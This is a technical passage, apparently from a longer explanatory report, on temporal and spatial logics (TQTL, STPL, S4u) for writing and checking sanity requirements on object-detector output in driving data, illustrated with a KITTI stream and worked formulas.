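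The table also shows how a detector error could make a stream pass. In frames 0, 3 and 5, the nearby pedestrian is probably the rider, whom SqueezeDet reported a second time. If SqueezeDet had repeated this error in frame 1 and given the box the same 0.63 as in frame 0, the stream would have satisfied the relaxed rule with a value of 0.03.

### How the antecedent masks a failure

In the first calculation, a margin of 0.05 masked the most serious failure possible (−∞) because max(−φ, ψ) measures the smallest change that would make the implication true. The stream would have satisfied the rule if the cyclist had kept its class in every frame, or if the detector had been slightly less sure about the cyclist. The second change is smaller, so it sets the value.

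Seen this way, the number is correct, but it's a poor measure of how badly the detector did. If SqueezeDet had given the cyclist a score of 0.95 in frame 0 and then changed the class as before, the value would have been −0.25. A detector that is rightly more confident at the start gets a worse value for the same later mistakes. With a score of 0.75 in frame 0, the value from that frame can't fall below −0.05, whether the object loses its class once or disappears permanently. No stream can score below −0.3, because no confidence score exceeds 1.

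Masking also distorts the comparison between the two rules. The overall score rises only from −0.05 to −0.03, while the consequent's value rises from −∞ to −0.03. Recording the values of the antecedent and the consequent separately makes this difference visible.

Removing the score from the antecedent would also end the masking. The antecedent would be +∞ for every cyclist, so the implication would equal the consequent, and the strict rule would have a value of −∞ on the KITTI stream. But the rule would also apply to doubtful detections, which the 0.7 threshold was meant to exclude.

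High values also need careful interpretation. If a detector never reports a cyclist, every implication has the value +∞, and so does the rule. Because □ takes a minimum, one object in one frame determines the value of a whole recording. Adding frames to a recording can lower the value of the cyclist rule but never raise it, so values from recordings of different lengths are not comparable.

### Pixels and probabilities in one minimum

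The relaxed rule takes the minimum of a distance margin, in pixels, and a score margin, which is a difference between confidence scores. The score margin lies between −0.6 and 0.4, while the distance margin can be in the hundreds. The two are similar in size only when the pedestrian is within about a pixel of the 40-pixel limit. Farther inside the limit the score margin sets the value, and farther outside it the distance margin does.

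Dividing distances by the width of the image puts both margins on a similar scale, but it changes which one determines the value. With the 1,100-pixel width that Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for this stream, the distance margin in frame 2 shrinks from 3.3 to 0.003, and the value for that frame drops from 0.05 to 0.003. Scaling by a positive constant never changes the sign, so the verdict stays the same. However, the size of the value, and any ranking of streams based on it, depends on a choice of units that is not part of the plain-English rule.

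### Dependence on calibration

Both results, −0.05 and −0.03, are differences between a confidence score and a threshold, so they are meaningful only if the scores are. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. The following table shows what the results of the two rules would be if SqueezeDet's cyclist scores were all slightly higher or lower, with the same boxes, classes and pedestrian scores.

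| Cyclist scores | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| lowered by 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| as reported | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| raised by 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

Lowering the scores reduces the cyclist's score in frame 0 to 0.69, which no longer triggers either rule, so the stream passes both. Raising the scores increases the one in frame 1 to 0.61, and the stream passes the relaxed rule but does worse on the strict one.

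Errors of this size are common. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) presents a detector built on an image-generating model and reports its detection calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the detector's scores and the share of its detections that are correct. The error was 8.5% on BDD100K and 8.7% on Cityscapes, two collections of driving images, which was lower than the error of a standard Faster R-CNN detector. These are averages for other detectors, so they can't be used to determine how far off SqueezeDet's 0.75 is. But a quality value of −0.05 is smaller in magnitude than the typical error of a detector whose developers considered it well calibrated.

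Calibration also tends to fail when conditions change. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors applied to unfamiliar kinds of images, a detector can become overconfident or underconfident on such images, by amounts that vary with class, object size and position in the image. A shift that affects cyclists but not pedestrians, as in the table above, is therefore plausible. The usual remedies, such as temperature scaling (dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant), need labelled data from the new conditions.

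Even successful recalibration leaves other errors in place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector's scores on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with added fog. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of two scores. The scores then matched the detector's accuracy better, but the fog still made its boxes less accurate.

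An engineer who recalibrates a detector also has to revisit the formulas. If the correction is strictly increasing and the engineer also applies it to the thresholds 0.7 and 0.6, every comparison keeps its truth value, so the verdict stays the same, though the margins change. If the thresholds don't change, the verdict can flip, as it does in the table.

### Statistical guarantees

A quality value is not a probability, so a value of 0.1 does not indicate how likely the detector is to satisfy the rule on the next drive. TQTL's definitions also do not include an error bar.

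For cameras that guide aircraft along taxiways, some researchers have estimated how often a classifier confuses each class with another and have put confidence intervals on the resulting model of the sensor. These intervals and quality values can't be converted into each other, because the intervals describe the classifier's average behaviour and a quality value describes the worst moment of one recording.

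*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes how Oksuz and colleagues chose a separate detector threshold for each class using validation data that resembled the training images. When they moved a detector trained on nuImages to driving images from another collection, it failed mostly by missing objects. Both this group and Kuzucu and colleagues set their thresholds once, so neither method guarantees a rate of missed objects under new conditions. The constants in a TQTL formula are also fixed, so a threshold of 0.7 that suits clear weather may exclude nearly every cyclist in fog. A rule about cyclists would then pass because it never applied.

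### STPL's return to true and false

Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) used TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet, but the later logics dropped TQTL's numerical quality values. Balakrishnan and colleagues' monitoring tool *PerceMon* (2021) still computes the "quality" of a formula, but they define this as either true or false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also use the term "quality value" in defining STPL, but assign only true or false.

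Project researchers Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) listed the question of which quantitative metrics are meaningful for perception requirements among their open challenges in a conference poster, *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that two older logics for spatial patterns, SSTL and SpaTeL, have numeric versions, which are easier to define because these logics describe space as a graph with fixed distances. They leave a numeric version of STPL to future work, and ask whether "meaningful robust semantics" could help generate test cases or even train neural networks without labels.

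A version of STPL with quality values would probably have to solve problems similar to those of TQTL. STPL adds statements about regions, such as "these two boxes overlap". The obvious margin for that statement is the shared area in square pixels, which would bring a third unit into the same minimum. This margin would also be zero for every pair of boxes that do not touch, whether one pixel apart or a thousand.

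## Reasoning about regions and bounding boxes

In TQTL, a bounding box is four numbers attached to an object. A formula can compare these numbers, or compare the distance between two box centres with 40 pixels, as the relaxed cyclist rule does. But TQTL has no expression for the region inside a box, so it can't describe the area where two boxes overlap. This limit affects two requirements that Hekmatnejad and colleagues give: objects should not "teleport" between frames, and a car's box should overlap its own earlier box by at least 10% of its area.

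TQTL can express some simple rules about regions by comparing numbers. For example, two upright boxes overlap if each one's left edge lies to the left of the other's right edge and each one's top edge lies above the other's bottom edge, which takes four comparisons. This approach gets clumsy when a rule involves many boxes, such as a rule about the area that a car's box has kept in common over ten frames. STPL formulas can build such regions directly.

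### The spatial logic S4u

STPL takes its region operations from S4u, a logic about sets of points in a space. The name combines the modal logic S4 with a "universal" operator that refers to the whole space at once. For a camera, the space is the image, and STPL gives each detected object *id* a region σ(id), its bounding box. Other regions are built from these:

| Expression | Region |
|---|---|
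| σ(id) | the box of object id |
| *T*ᶜ | everything in the image outside *T* (the complement) |
| *T*₁ ⊓ *T*₂ | the points in both regions (the intersection) |
| *T*₁ ⊔ *T*₂ | the points in at least one of them (the union) |
| **I** *T* | *T* without its edge (the interior) |

These expressions, called spatial terms, evaluate to regions, so a formula needs a test that turns a region into true or false. S4u's basic test, written here as nonempty(*T*), is true if *T* contains at least one point. STPL writes this test as an ∃ in a box, which is unrelated to the object quantifier ∃id. The dual test, everywhere(*T*), is true if *T* fills the whole image, and it abbreviates ¬nonempty(*T*ᶜ).

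With these pieces a formula can say that one box lies inside another. *T*₁ is part of *T*₂, written *T*₁ ⊆ *T*₂, if every point is either outside *T*₁ or inside *T*₂, which is everywhere(*T*₁ᶜ ⊔ *T*₂). In the KITTI stream, σ(3) ⊆ σ(2) is true in frames 0, 3 and 5, where SqueezeDet probably reported the rider as a separate pedestrian. A rule against such double detections would be

□∀id₁.∀id₂.((C(id₁) = pedestrian ∧ C(id₂) = cyclist) → ¬(σ(id₁) ⊆ σ(id₂)))

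The stream violates it at frame 0. A real pedestrian standing behind a cyclist would violate it too.

The interior operator **I** matters when boxes only touch. If one box ends at *x* = 100 and its neighbour starts there, their intersection is a line, so nonempty(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) is true. But the interior of a line is empty, so nonempty(**I**(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂))) is false.

STPL formulas can also compute the area of a term and compare it with a constant or with a multiple of another area. In frame 3, the box of the "car" with ID 4 overlaps the box of the pedestrian with ID 5 by 11,040 square pixels. That is 86% of the pedestrian's box, so SqueezeDet probably reported one object under two classes.

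Rules about bounding-box area need a tolerance for detector noise. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the requirement that a car's box never grows, which would mean that no car is getting closer. In the example, the car on the left violates this requirement because its box grows from 20,436 to 20,736 square pixels between frames 1 and 2, a 1.5% increase that could easily be noise. The box's largest increase over any earlier frame is 1.7%, so the car would satisfy a rule that allows 2% growth.

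A spatial term can refer to at most as many objects as the formula has variables. An engineer can write "these two cars together hide the pedestrian" as σ(id₁) ⊆ σ(id₂) ⊔ σ(id₃), but no term expresses the union of all boxes in a frame when the number of boxes isn't fixed in advance.

### Regions over time

STPL's spatial terms can also contain temporal operators, marked here with a small s. These operators act on regions as the ordinary temporal operators act on truth values, with union in place of "or" and intersection in place of "and".

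- **Spatial next** (○ˢ*T*) is the region that *T* occupies in the next frame. In the last frame it is empty.
- **Spatial eventually** (◇ˢ*T*) is the union of *T* over the current and all later frames.
- **Spatial always** (□ˢ*T*) is the intersection of *T* over the same frames.
- **Spatial until** (*T*₁ Uˢ *T*₂) contains each point that lies in *T*₂ in some frame from now on and in *T*₁ in every frame before that one, starting from the current frame.

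These operators can have time limits attached, as in MTL. For the car on the left, □ˢ[0, 0.12] σ(id) at frame 0 is the region that its box covers in all of frames 0 to 3. The intersection of upright boxes is itself an upright box, bounded by the innermost edges:

| Edge | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Common region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 61 (largest) |
| Top | 151 | 152 | 143 | 139 | 152 (largest) |
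| Right | 220 | 217 | 220 | 216 | 216 (smallest) |
| Bottom | 287 | 283 | 271 | 266 | 266 (smallest) |

The common region is 155 pixels wide and 114 high, or 17,670 square pixels, which is 80% of the box in frame 0. The union over the same frames is 24,214 square pixels. It has small steps at its corners, so a monitor can't store it as a single rectangle.

The position of the nonempty test in the formula changes its meaning. The formula □ nonempty(σ(id)) means that the object has a box in every frame, while nonempty(□ˢσ(id)) means that the same point of the image lies inside the object's box in every frame. The object with ID 3 has a box in each of frames 0 to 3, so the first formula is true over those frames. The second is false because the box spans *x* = 522 to 632 in frame 0 and *x* = 877 to 972 in frame 1, so no point lies in both.

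For *eventually*, it makes no difference whether the operator is inside or outside the nonempty test. A union is nonempty exactly when one of its parts is, so nonempty(◇ˢ*T*) and ◇ nonempty(*T*) are equivalent. Spatial eventually is useful when a formula then measures the union or intersects it with something else. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues express "the object does not move in the image" as □ˢσ(id) = ◇ˢσ(id), because a box's intersection and union over time are equal only if the box never changes. No real detector would satisfy this, but the ratio of the intersection's area to the union's indicates how steady a box is. For the car on the left over all six frames, the ratio is 17,360 / 24,720, or 0.70.

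Spatial until can pick out a place where one detection replaces another. For example, the monitor might evaluate σ(3) Uˢ σ(4) at frame 1, with the IDs fixed in advance and an absent object counted as an empty region. ID 3 is a pedestrian, and ID 4 next appears in frame 3, as a car. The part of the car's box that the pedestrian's box covered in both frames 1 and 2 runs from *x* = 926 to 972 and from *y* = 136 to 302 (7,636 square pixels), so the detector reported a car there right after reporting a pedestrian.

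Three details can produce misleading results:

- After ∀id@*x*, σ(id) stays fixed at the box from frame *x*, so □ˢσ(id) is just that box. The formula needs ∀id instead.
- If no frame falls within the time limits, spatial always is the whole image. At 25 frames per second, □ˢ[0.01, 0.03] σ(id) contains no frame, so nonempty is true whatever the detector does.
- Hekmatnejad and colleagues' algorithm marks the box of an absent object as undefined and not as empty, so a rule about objects that may disappear needs a condition such as *gone*.

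Requiring an object's bounding boxes to share a common point is also demanding over long periods. A box of constant size no longer overlaps its original position once it has moved sideways by its own width, as happens with almost every object the vehicle passes.

### The 10% overlap requirement

In English, the requirement that Hekmatnejad and colleagues start from is that the camera's frame rate is high enough for the boxes of all detected cars to overlap themselves for at least three frames and by at least 10% of their area. Let *new* stand for ⊙ʷ∀id₃.¬(id₃ = id₁), the condition that the object was not in the previous frame, and let F be the number of the current frame. Their formula is then equivalent to

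□∀id₁@*x*.(*new* → □((1 ≤ F − *x* ∧ F − *x* ≤ 3) → ∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(id₂)))))

Here σ(id₁) is the object's box in the frame where it first appeared, and σ(id₂) is its box in the frame being checked. The formula compares each of the next three boxes with the first one. It accepts objects that disappear, because ∀id₂ is then vacuously true.

Four objects are new in frame 0. The table shows how much of each later box lies inside the first:

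| ID | Class in frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | cyclist | 91% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 | pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 4 | pedestrian | absent | absent | 31% |

The objects that first appear in frames 3 and 5 do not appear again, so they do not violate the formula. The object with ID 3 violates it in frames 1 and 2, although Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the stream satisfies the formula.

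The formula is stricter than the English requirement, which mentions only cars. Adding C(id₁) = car to the condition leaves only ID 1 and the one-frame "car" in frame 3 to check, and the stream then satisfies the formula with a lowest overlap of 89%. The reported result could also come from using *weak next* instead of *weak previous* in the condition *new*, which would then select objects that are about to disappear. The stream satisfies that version because the only overlaps left to check are those of ID 4 between frames 0 and 3 (31%) and of ID 3 between frames 3 and 5 (76%).

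The violation comes from the hand-assigned IDs, since ID 3 switches between the person in the middle and the person on the right. If the person on the right had kept one ID, the overlaps would be 81%, 42% and 24%, the person in the middle would reach 82% in frame 3, and every object would pass.

The falling overlaps on the right show why the requirement is about frame rate. That person's box moves about 26 pixels to the right per frame and is at most 95 pixels wide, so after four frames it would probably no longer overlap its starting position. At half the frame rate, that would happen by the second frame, and the rule would fail even if the detector made no mistakes.

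The formula divides by the area of the later box, so it does not notice when a box shrinks. When ID 2 jumps to the narrow pedestrian box in frame 4, the new box lies entirely inside the old one, so the formula's ratio is 100%, although the IoU is only 0.43. An engineer who wants to catch such changes can compare the intersection with the union:

Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.5 × Area(σ(id₁) ⊔ σ(id₂))

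Every point of this comparison is available in the STPL grammar, and the same form gives an IoU test with any other threshold.

### Lidar points and lines of sight

Regions can also be three-dimensional. STPL allows upright boxes and other shapes with flat sides, and uses volume in place of area. A stream can contain other attributes, such as the lidar points that belong to an object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add a function E(id), which is true if an object's box contains no lidar points. The formula □∀id.¬E(id) then requires every box to contain at least one point.

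Hekmatnejad and colleagues apply STPL to nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with camera and lidar data. In one scene, a car is visible in the camera image but has no associated lidar points and no box. In the next frame it has both. To catch such cases, they require that a car in the drivable area ahead was also present in the previous frame, and farther away. The scene violates this rule because the car has no earlier box. They ignore height and view the scene from above, so two-dimensional regions are enough.

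This rule would also flag cars that the lidar never missed. The English version describes cars driving toward the vehicle, but the formula applies to any car in that area, so a car that pulls away violates it too. The formula also ties only the drivable area to the current frame. Taken literally, both distances come from the previous frame, and since no car is farther away than itself, no car could satisfy the rule after the first frame. Tying the car to the current frame as well fixes this.

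In another scene, a car on the vehicle's left is hidden behind a second car for two frames. The perception output still contains a box for it, but the box has no lidar points. A good tracker may be right to keep the box, since the car is still there. A rule that every box must contain points would reject it, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues allow empty boxes while a car is hidden. They add a function V that is true if two cars are both visible from a given viewpoint. Their formula looks for two cars, id₁ and id₂, that are between 1 and 6 metres to the left, move in the same direction, have points in their boxes and are both visible, but are not both visible in the next frame. From that next frame until both are visible again, the box for id₁ must be empty and the box for id₂ must not.

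Any pair of cars that meets this condition violates the formula as printed. The condition is symmetric, so if it holds for cars A and B, it also holds for B and A. The quantifiers cover both orders, so the formula requires A to be empty and B not, and also the reverse. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the scene satisfies the formula, but this is true only for the order in which id₁ is the hidden car. Also requiring id₁ to be farther from the vehicle than id₂ would remove the contradiction.

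E and V are not part of S4u. A program outside the logic computes whether one car blocks the view of another, and the formula uses the answer, so the result of the rule also depends on that program. In camera images, where no such program is available, an STPL formula can use overlapping boxes as a rough sign that one object hides another.

### Other logics of space and time

Several earlier logics add spatial reasoning to STL, but most describe patterns in a fixed space. STQL, the earlier version of STPL, already combined TQTL with S4u. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitor STQL with PerceMon.

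| Logic | How it describes space | What it can express | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSTL | a graph of locations with distances between them | a condition holds somewhere within a given distance, or an area is surrounded by another | objects, and regions that belong to them |
| SpaTeL | an image divided into quadrants, again and again | patterns at different levels of detail, and how they change | objects, and time inside a spatial pattern |
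| STSL | regions, as in S4u | regions that change over time | object quantifiers and freeze quantifiers |
| STPL | regions that belong to detected objects | the same object's region in different frames | numerical quality values |

SSTL suits systems whose locations are fixed. *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (2017) applies it to a bike-sharing network, where a formula could state that a station with a free bike lies within a certain distance. SSTL's spatial and temporal operators can be nested in any order, so a formula can say "somewhere nearby, a bike will always be available" as well as "there will always be a bike somewhere nearby". SpaTeL allows only the second kind of formula, because its temporal formulas use spatial patterns as their basic statements.

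SSTL, unlike STPL, has a *surrounded* operator. A location satisfies this operator if it lies in an area where one condition holds and another condition holds all along the outside of that area. But SSTL cannot express whether the same object overlaps itself in two frames, because its graph represents places and does not track an object's identity as it moves between them.

A graph can also represent moving objects. *MOONLIGHT* (Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitoring tool for mobile entities. It represents each entity as a node and allows attributes on both nodes and edges. This would suit detected cars better than SSTL's fixed locations do. But a node has no spatial extent, so another program would have to compute the overlap of two boxes and store it as an attribute before the monitor could use it.

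STSL is closest to STPL, since it also uses S4u. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, it can't express the 10% overlap requirement because it can't quantify over all the cars in a frame. They also argue that it adds nothing to STL in practice, because its published applications concern numerical trajectories and their formulas can be rewritten in STL. This is a rival group's assessment of how STSL has been used, so it doesn't show that S4u is unnecessary in general.

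Newer work uses S4u without a full temporal logic. Yu and Waga's *Timed Perception Pattern Matching using Spatial Timed Automata* combines S4u conditions on each frame with clocks. They give the example of finding stretches in which a pedestrian is within 3 metres of the car for at least 0.5 seconds. STPL can express this condition with a freeze quantifier and a distance function.

Adding space to a temporal logic can make it much harder to decide whether any stream could satisfy a given formula, which an engineer might ask to check whether a requirement contradicts itself. *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (2011) studies this question for combinations of linear temporal logic, which has no time limits, with several logics of space, including RCC-8, which distinguishes eight relations between two regions, such as overlapping, touching and lying inside. For one combination with RCC-8,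 the question is no harder than for the temporal logic alone. For slightly more expressive combinations, the memory needed in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and others may be undecidable, meaning that no program could always answer the question. A monitor does not need to answer this question because it checks one given recording with a finite number of frames and boxes.

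## Writing requirements that need no ground truth

A sanity condition is a requirement that a monitor can check on perception output alone. For example, a monitor can check whether a pedestrian turns into a car from one frame to the next without any labels, because real pedestrians never do this. Checking whether a detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres, however, requires someone to label the pedestrians first. Fainekos and colleagues point out that their cyclist rule is a sanity condition, since it "would not need ground truth data".

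A sanity condition uses a fact about the physical world to show that two outputs can't both be correct. If the detector labels a person as a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, at least one label is wrong, because nobody can get off a bicycle in the 0.04 seconds between frames. The monitor can't tell which label is wrong. It also can't detect an error that the detector repeats in every frame, such as always labeling a cyclist as a pedestrian.

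Fainekos and colleagues see a practical need for such rules because car makers have no systematic way to test the perception components they buy, and suppliers have no formal way to specify their target performance. A car maker can check a sanity condition on any recording, including unlabelled ones.

### Five families

The formulas below adapt requirements by Hekmatnejad and colleagues and, for smooth trajectories, by Balakrishnan and colleagues. As before, *new* means the object was not in the previous frame, *gone* means no object in the frame has the object's ID, and F is the current frame number.

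| Family | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stable class | An object keeps its class. | □∀id₁@*x*.□∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → C(id₂) = C(id₁)) |
| Persistence | A new object stays for at least two more frames. | □∀id₁@*x*.(*new* → □(F − *x* ≤ 2 → ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁))) |
| Limited confidence drop | An object's score never falls more than 10% below an earlier score. | □∀id₁@*x*.□∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → P(id₂) ≥ 0.9 × P(id₁)) |
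| Smooth trajectory | At least 30% of an object's box lies inside its box from the previous frame. | □∀id₁@*x*.⊙ʷ∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(id₁))) |
| Explained disappearance | An object with a high score vanishes only at the image border or behind another object. | □∀id₁@*x*.((*high* ∧ *far* ∧ ○*gone*) → *hidden*) |

The rules for class, confidence and trajectory use ∀id₂, so they are automatically satisfied when an object is absent. A detector could pass all three by dropping an object whenever its detection is uncertain. The persistence rule uses ∃id₂, which requires the object to be present, so it makes sense to combine it with the others.

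### Disappearance behind another object

The last rule in the table has four parts:

- *high* is P(id₁) > 0.8.
- *far* means that all four edges of the object's box are at least a chosen number of pixels from the image border.
- ○*gone* means that the object is missing from the next frame. Because this is the ordinary *next*, the rule does not apply in the last frame. With *weak next*, every object would count as vanishing when the recording ends.
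- *hidden* is ∃id₃.(id₃ ≠ id₁ ∧ nonempty(σ(id₁) ⊓ (σ(id₃) ⊔ ○ˢσ(id₃)))). Some other object's box, in this frame or the next, overlaps the box of the vanishing object.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues write *hidden* with one more variable, but the meaning is the same. They also give a simpler version that compares the distance between the centres of the two boxes with a threshold, and call it less realistic. The centre of a long truck, for example, can be far from the car it hides.

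The KITTI stream satisfies the rule without testing it, since only the car on the left scores above 0.8 and it never disappears. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 and counting every box as far from the border brings three disappearances under the rule, and all three pass:

| Disappearance | Box that "hides" the object | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| ID 4 after frame 0 | ID 3 in frame 1 | The same person has a new ID. |
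| ID 3 after frame 3 | ID 2 in frames 3 and 4 | The second box on the rider has a new ID, and the cyclist box is missing. |
| ID 5 after frame 3 | ID 4 in frame 3 | SqueezeDet reported one object as a pedestrian and a car, then missed it. |

Probably none of the three was hidden. Under this rule, a change of ID or a double detection counts as an occlusion, because the "other" box that overlaps the vanished object belongs to the same object.

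A stricter version would drop σ(id₃) and keep only ○ˢσ(id₃), since a real obstacle remains after the object behind it vanishes. ID 5 would then violate the rule, because the box on top of it disappears at the same time. IDs 3 and 4 would still pass. The stricter version would also raise a false alarm whenever the detector misses the obstacle for one frame.

Balakrishnan and colleagues check the opposite case, an object that appears out of nowhere. An object with a score above 0.8 that is far from the image margins must already have had a score above 0.7 in the previous frame:

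□∀id₁@*x*.((P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ *far*) → ⊙∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7))

This rule is meant for detectors that lose an object for a few frames. Because the rule looks backwards, the monitor reports the gap only when the object returns, and never reports an object that the detector has lost for good. It also reports some correct behaviour. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector recognises them at once with a score of 0.85, the rule evaluates to false.

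### An implication under "there exists"

The trajectory rule that Balakrishnan and colleagues print differs from the one in the table. In STPL notation, it is

∀id₁@*x*.⊙∃id₂@*y*.(id₂ = id₁ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(id₁)))

The class rule fails in the same way when written with ∃ and →, because any object with a different ID makes the implication true regardless of the boxes. The formula can be false only if the previous frame is empty or contains only the object itself.

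The preprint and the published conference paper both contain this implication, so it is not a text-conversion error. The two ways to repair the implication treat new objects differently. The table lists the violations in frames 1 to 5 of the KITTI stream.

| Version | Objects that violate it |
|---|---|
| ∃id₂ with →, as printed | none |
| ∃id₂ with ∧ | ID 3 in frame 1; IDs 3, 4 and 5 in frame 3; ID 3 in frame 5 |
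| ∀id₂ with → | ID 3 in frames 1 and 3 |

ID 3 jumps more than 300 pixels to the right in frame 1 and back in frame 3, which the rule should catch. The version with ∃ and ∧ also rejects every object that has no box in the previous frame, including every new object. The version with ∀ and → accepts these objects and is probably what Balakrishnan and colleagues meant.

The printed formula also needs a □ at the front in an offline monitor, which evaluates a formula only once, at frame 0. Without the □, the monitor would not check the rest of the recording. Balakrishnan and colleagues' tool evaluates the formula again at every new frame, so it needs no □.

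Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the same implication under ∃ in the November 2023 preprint of the STPL paper, in a template for matching objects by ID. A mistake in a template is worse than one in an example, because people copy templates. Their rules for persistence and overlap pair the quantifiers correctly. The reverse mistake, ∀id₂ with ∧, is easier to notice. The formula ∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ …) requires every object in the frame to have the same ID, so it fails as soon as a second object is in view.

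### Other formulas that miss their meaning

Some formulas pair the quantifiers correctly and still don't match the English. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' full rule for stable classes gives the detector one second to classify a new object, "after which the object does not change class until it disappears". For an object that has no class yet, which they write as class 0, the formula requires

◇(τ − *x* ≤ 1 ∧ F − *x* ≥ 1 ∧ □∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ C(id₂) > 0))

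The ∃ after □ requires the object to be present in every remaining frame. If the detector classifies a pedestrian after half a second and the pedestrian walks out of view ten seconds later, the formula is false. Writing ∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → C(id₂) > 0) instead allows the pedestrian to leave, but it also accepts an object that vanishes before the detector classifies it, so the persistence rule has to catch that case.

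The position of □ matters too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give two versions of a rule that all boxes stay fixed, one starting with ∀id₁@*x*.□ and the other with □∀id₁@*x*.□. The first checks only the objects in frame 0, so the box for ID 5, which first appears in frame 3, could change in any way without violating it.

A small difference in a threshold can also decide whether a rule applies. Another of their rules requires any object with a pedestrian score above 0.8 to remain a pedestrian with a score above 0.7 for one second, without overlapping any other box. The highest pedestrian score in the KITTI stream is exactly 0.80, for ID 2 in frame 4, so the stream satisfies the rule because it never applies. If the threshold were "at least 0.8", the stream would violate the rule, since ID 2 is a cyclist in frame 5.

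### Loosening a rule

The first draft of a sanity condition is usually too strict for a real detector. The confidence rule in the table starts a new comparison from every frame in which an object appears. For ID 2, this gives:

| Starting frame | Score | Lowest score allowed later | Lowest later score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.57 | violated |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.513 | 0.59 | satisfied |
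| 2 | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.59 | satisfied |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.531 | 0.62 | satisfied |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 | violated |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.558 | none | satisfied |

The other objects all pass. One way to loosen the rule is to check only new objects, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues do in a revised version of one of their formulas:

□∀id₁@*x*.(*new* → □∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → P(id₂) ≥ 0.9 × P(id₁)))

ID 2 is new only in frame 0, so the violation from frame 4 disappears and the one from frame 0 remains. That is an improvement in this stream, because the score of 0.80 belongs to the narrow pedestrian box that probably received ID 2 by mistake, so the fall to 0.62 is between the scores of two different boxes.

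However, the restriction does not remove false alarms in general. It makes an object's first score the standard for all later ones, and that score is often low because the object is still far away. If the recording started at frame 1, ID 2 would be new there with a score of 0.57. Every later score is above 0.513, so the stream would pass even though the score falls from 0.80 to 0.62 at the end. An object that flickers also becomes new each time it returns, which resets the standard.

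The condition *new* is easy to miscopy. The symbol for *previous* is a circle with a dot in STPL and a circle with a dash in Balakrishnan and colleagues' notation, while *next* is an empty circle in both. Software that converts a PDF to text often loses the dot or the dash, which turns *previous* into *next*. In the loosened confidence rule, *new* would then select objects that are about to disappear. The monitor would check ID 2 only from frame 5, where no later frames remain, and the KITTI stream would pass. An engineer who wants to reuse a formula from the STPL paper should compare it with the typeset journal version, which Toyota's *STPL* announces in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*.

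A rule can also tolerate a certain number of bad frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the correct class in at least four out of five frames. STPL has no operator for counting, so the formula has to rule out two bad frames in the same window of five. Let *other* be ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ ¬(C(id₂) = C(id₁))), which means that the object is present with a different class. One way to write the rule is

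□∀id₁@*x*.¬◇(F − *x* ≤ 4 ∧ *other* ∧ ○◇(F − *x* ≤ 4 ∧ *other*))

ID 2 still violates it, because frames 0 to 4 contain two pedestrian labels. If someone corrects the numbering in frame 4, the cyclist is missing there and only frame 2 has the wrong class. One wrong frame in five should be acceptable, but the formula is still false. When the monitor starts from frame 2, it compares later labels with "pedestrian" and counts the correct labels in frames 3 and 5 as two errors.

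Naming the classes fixes the formula. For SqueezeDet's three classes, it should require that in each window the same class (*car*, *cyclist* or *pedestrian*) fits the object in all but at most one frame. This takes three copies of the part after ∀id₁@*x*, joined by "or", with C(id₁) replaced by a different class in each. The corrected stream satisfies this version, and the original one still violates it. Such formulas grow as more bad frames are allowed. Allowing one takes two nested uses of ◇, and allowing ten in a hundred takes eleven.

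Rules about disappearance often exclude the edges of the image, since objects leave the picture there. The excluded margin has to be wider than the distance an object can move in the time the rule covers. The person on the right of the KITTI images moves about 26 pixels per frame, so a rule about the next frame needs a margin of roughly 30 pixels, and a rule about the next five frames needs about 130. But a pedestrian who steps off the kerb often enters the picture from the side, and a rule with a wide margin ignores them when they first appear.

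### Matching objects by their boxes

All five rules use id₂ = id₁ to find the same object in another frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker has given every object a unique ID. They write that dropping this assumption would require reasoning about probabilities, which they leave out. For some rules, they suggest using overlapping boxes instead of equal IDs. Other rules, such as the rule that every box contains a lidar point, do not need IDs.

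Applied to stable classes, with IoU as the measure of overlap, this gives

□∀id₁@*x*.○ʷ∀id₂.(IoU(id₁, id₂) ≥ 0.5 → C(id₂) = C(id₁))

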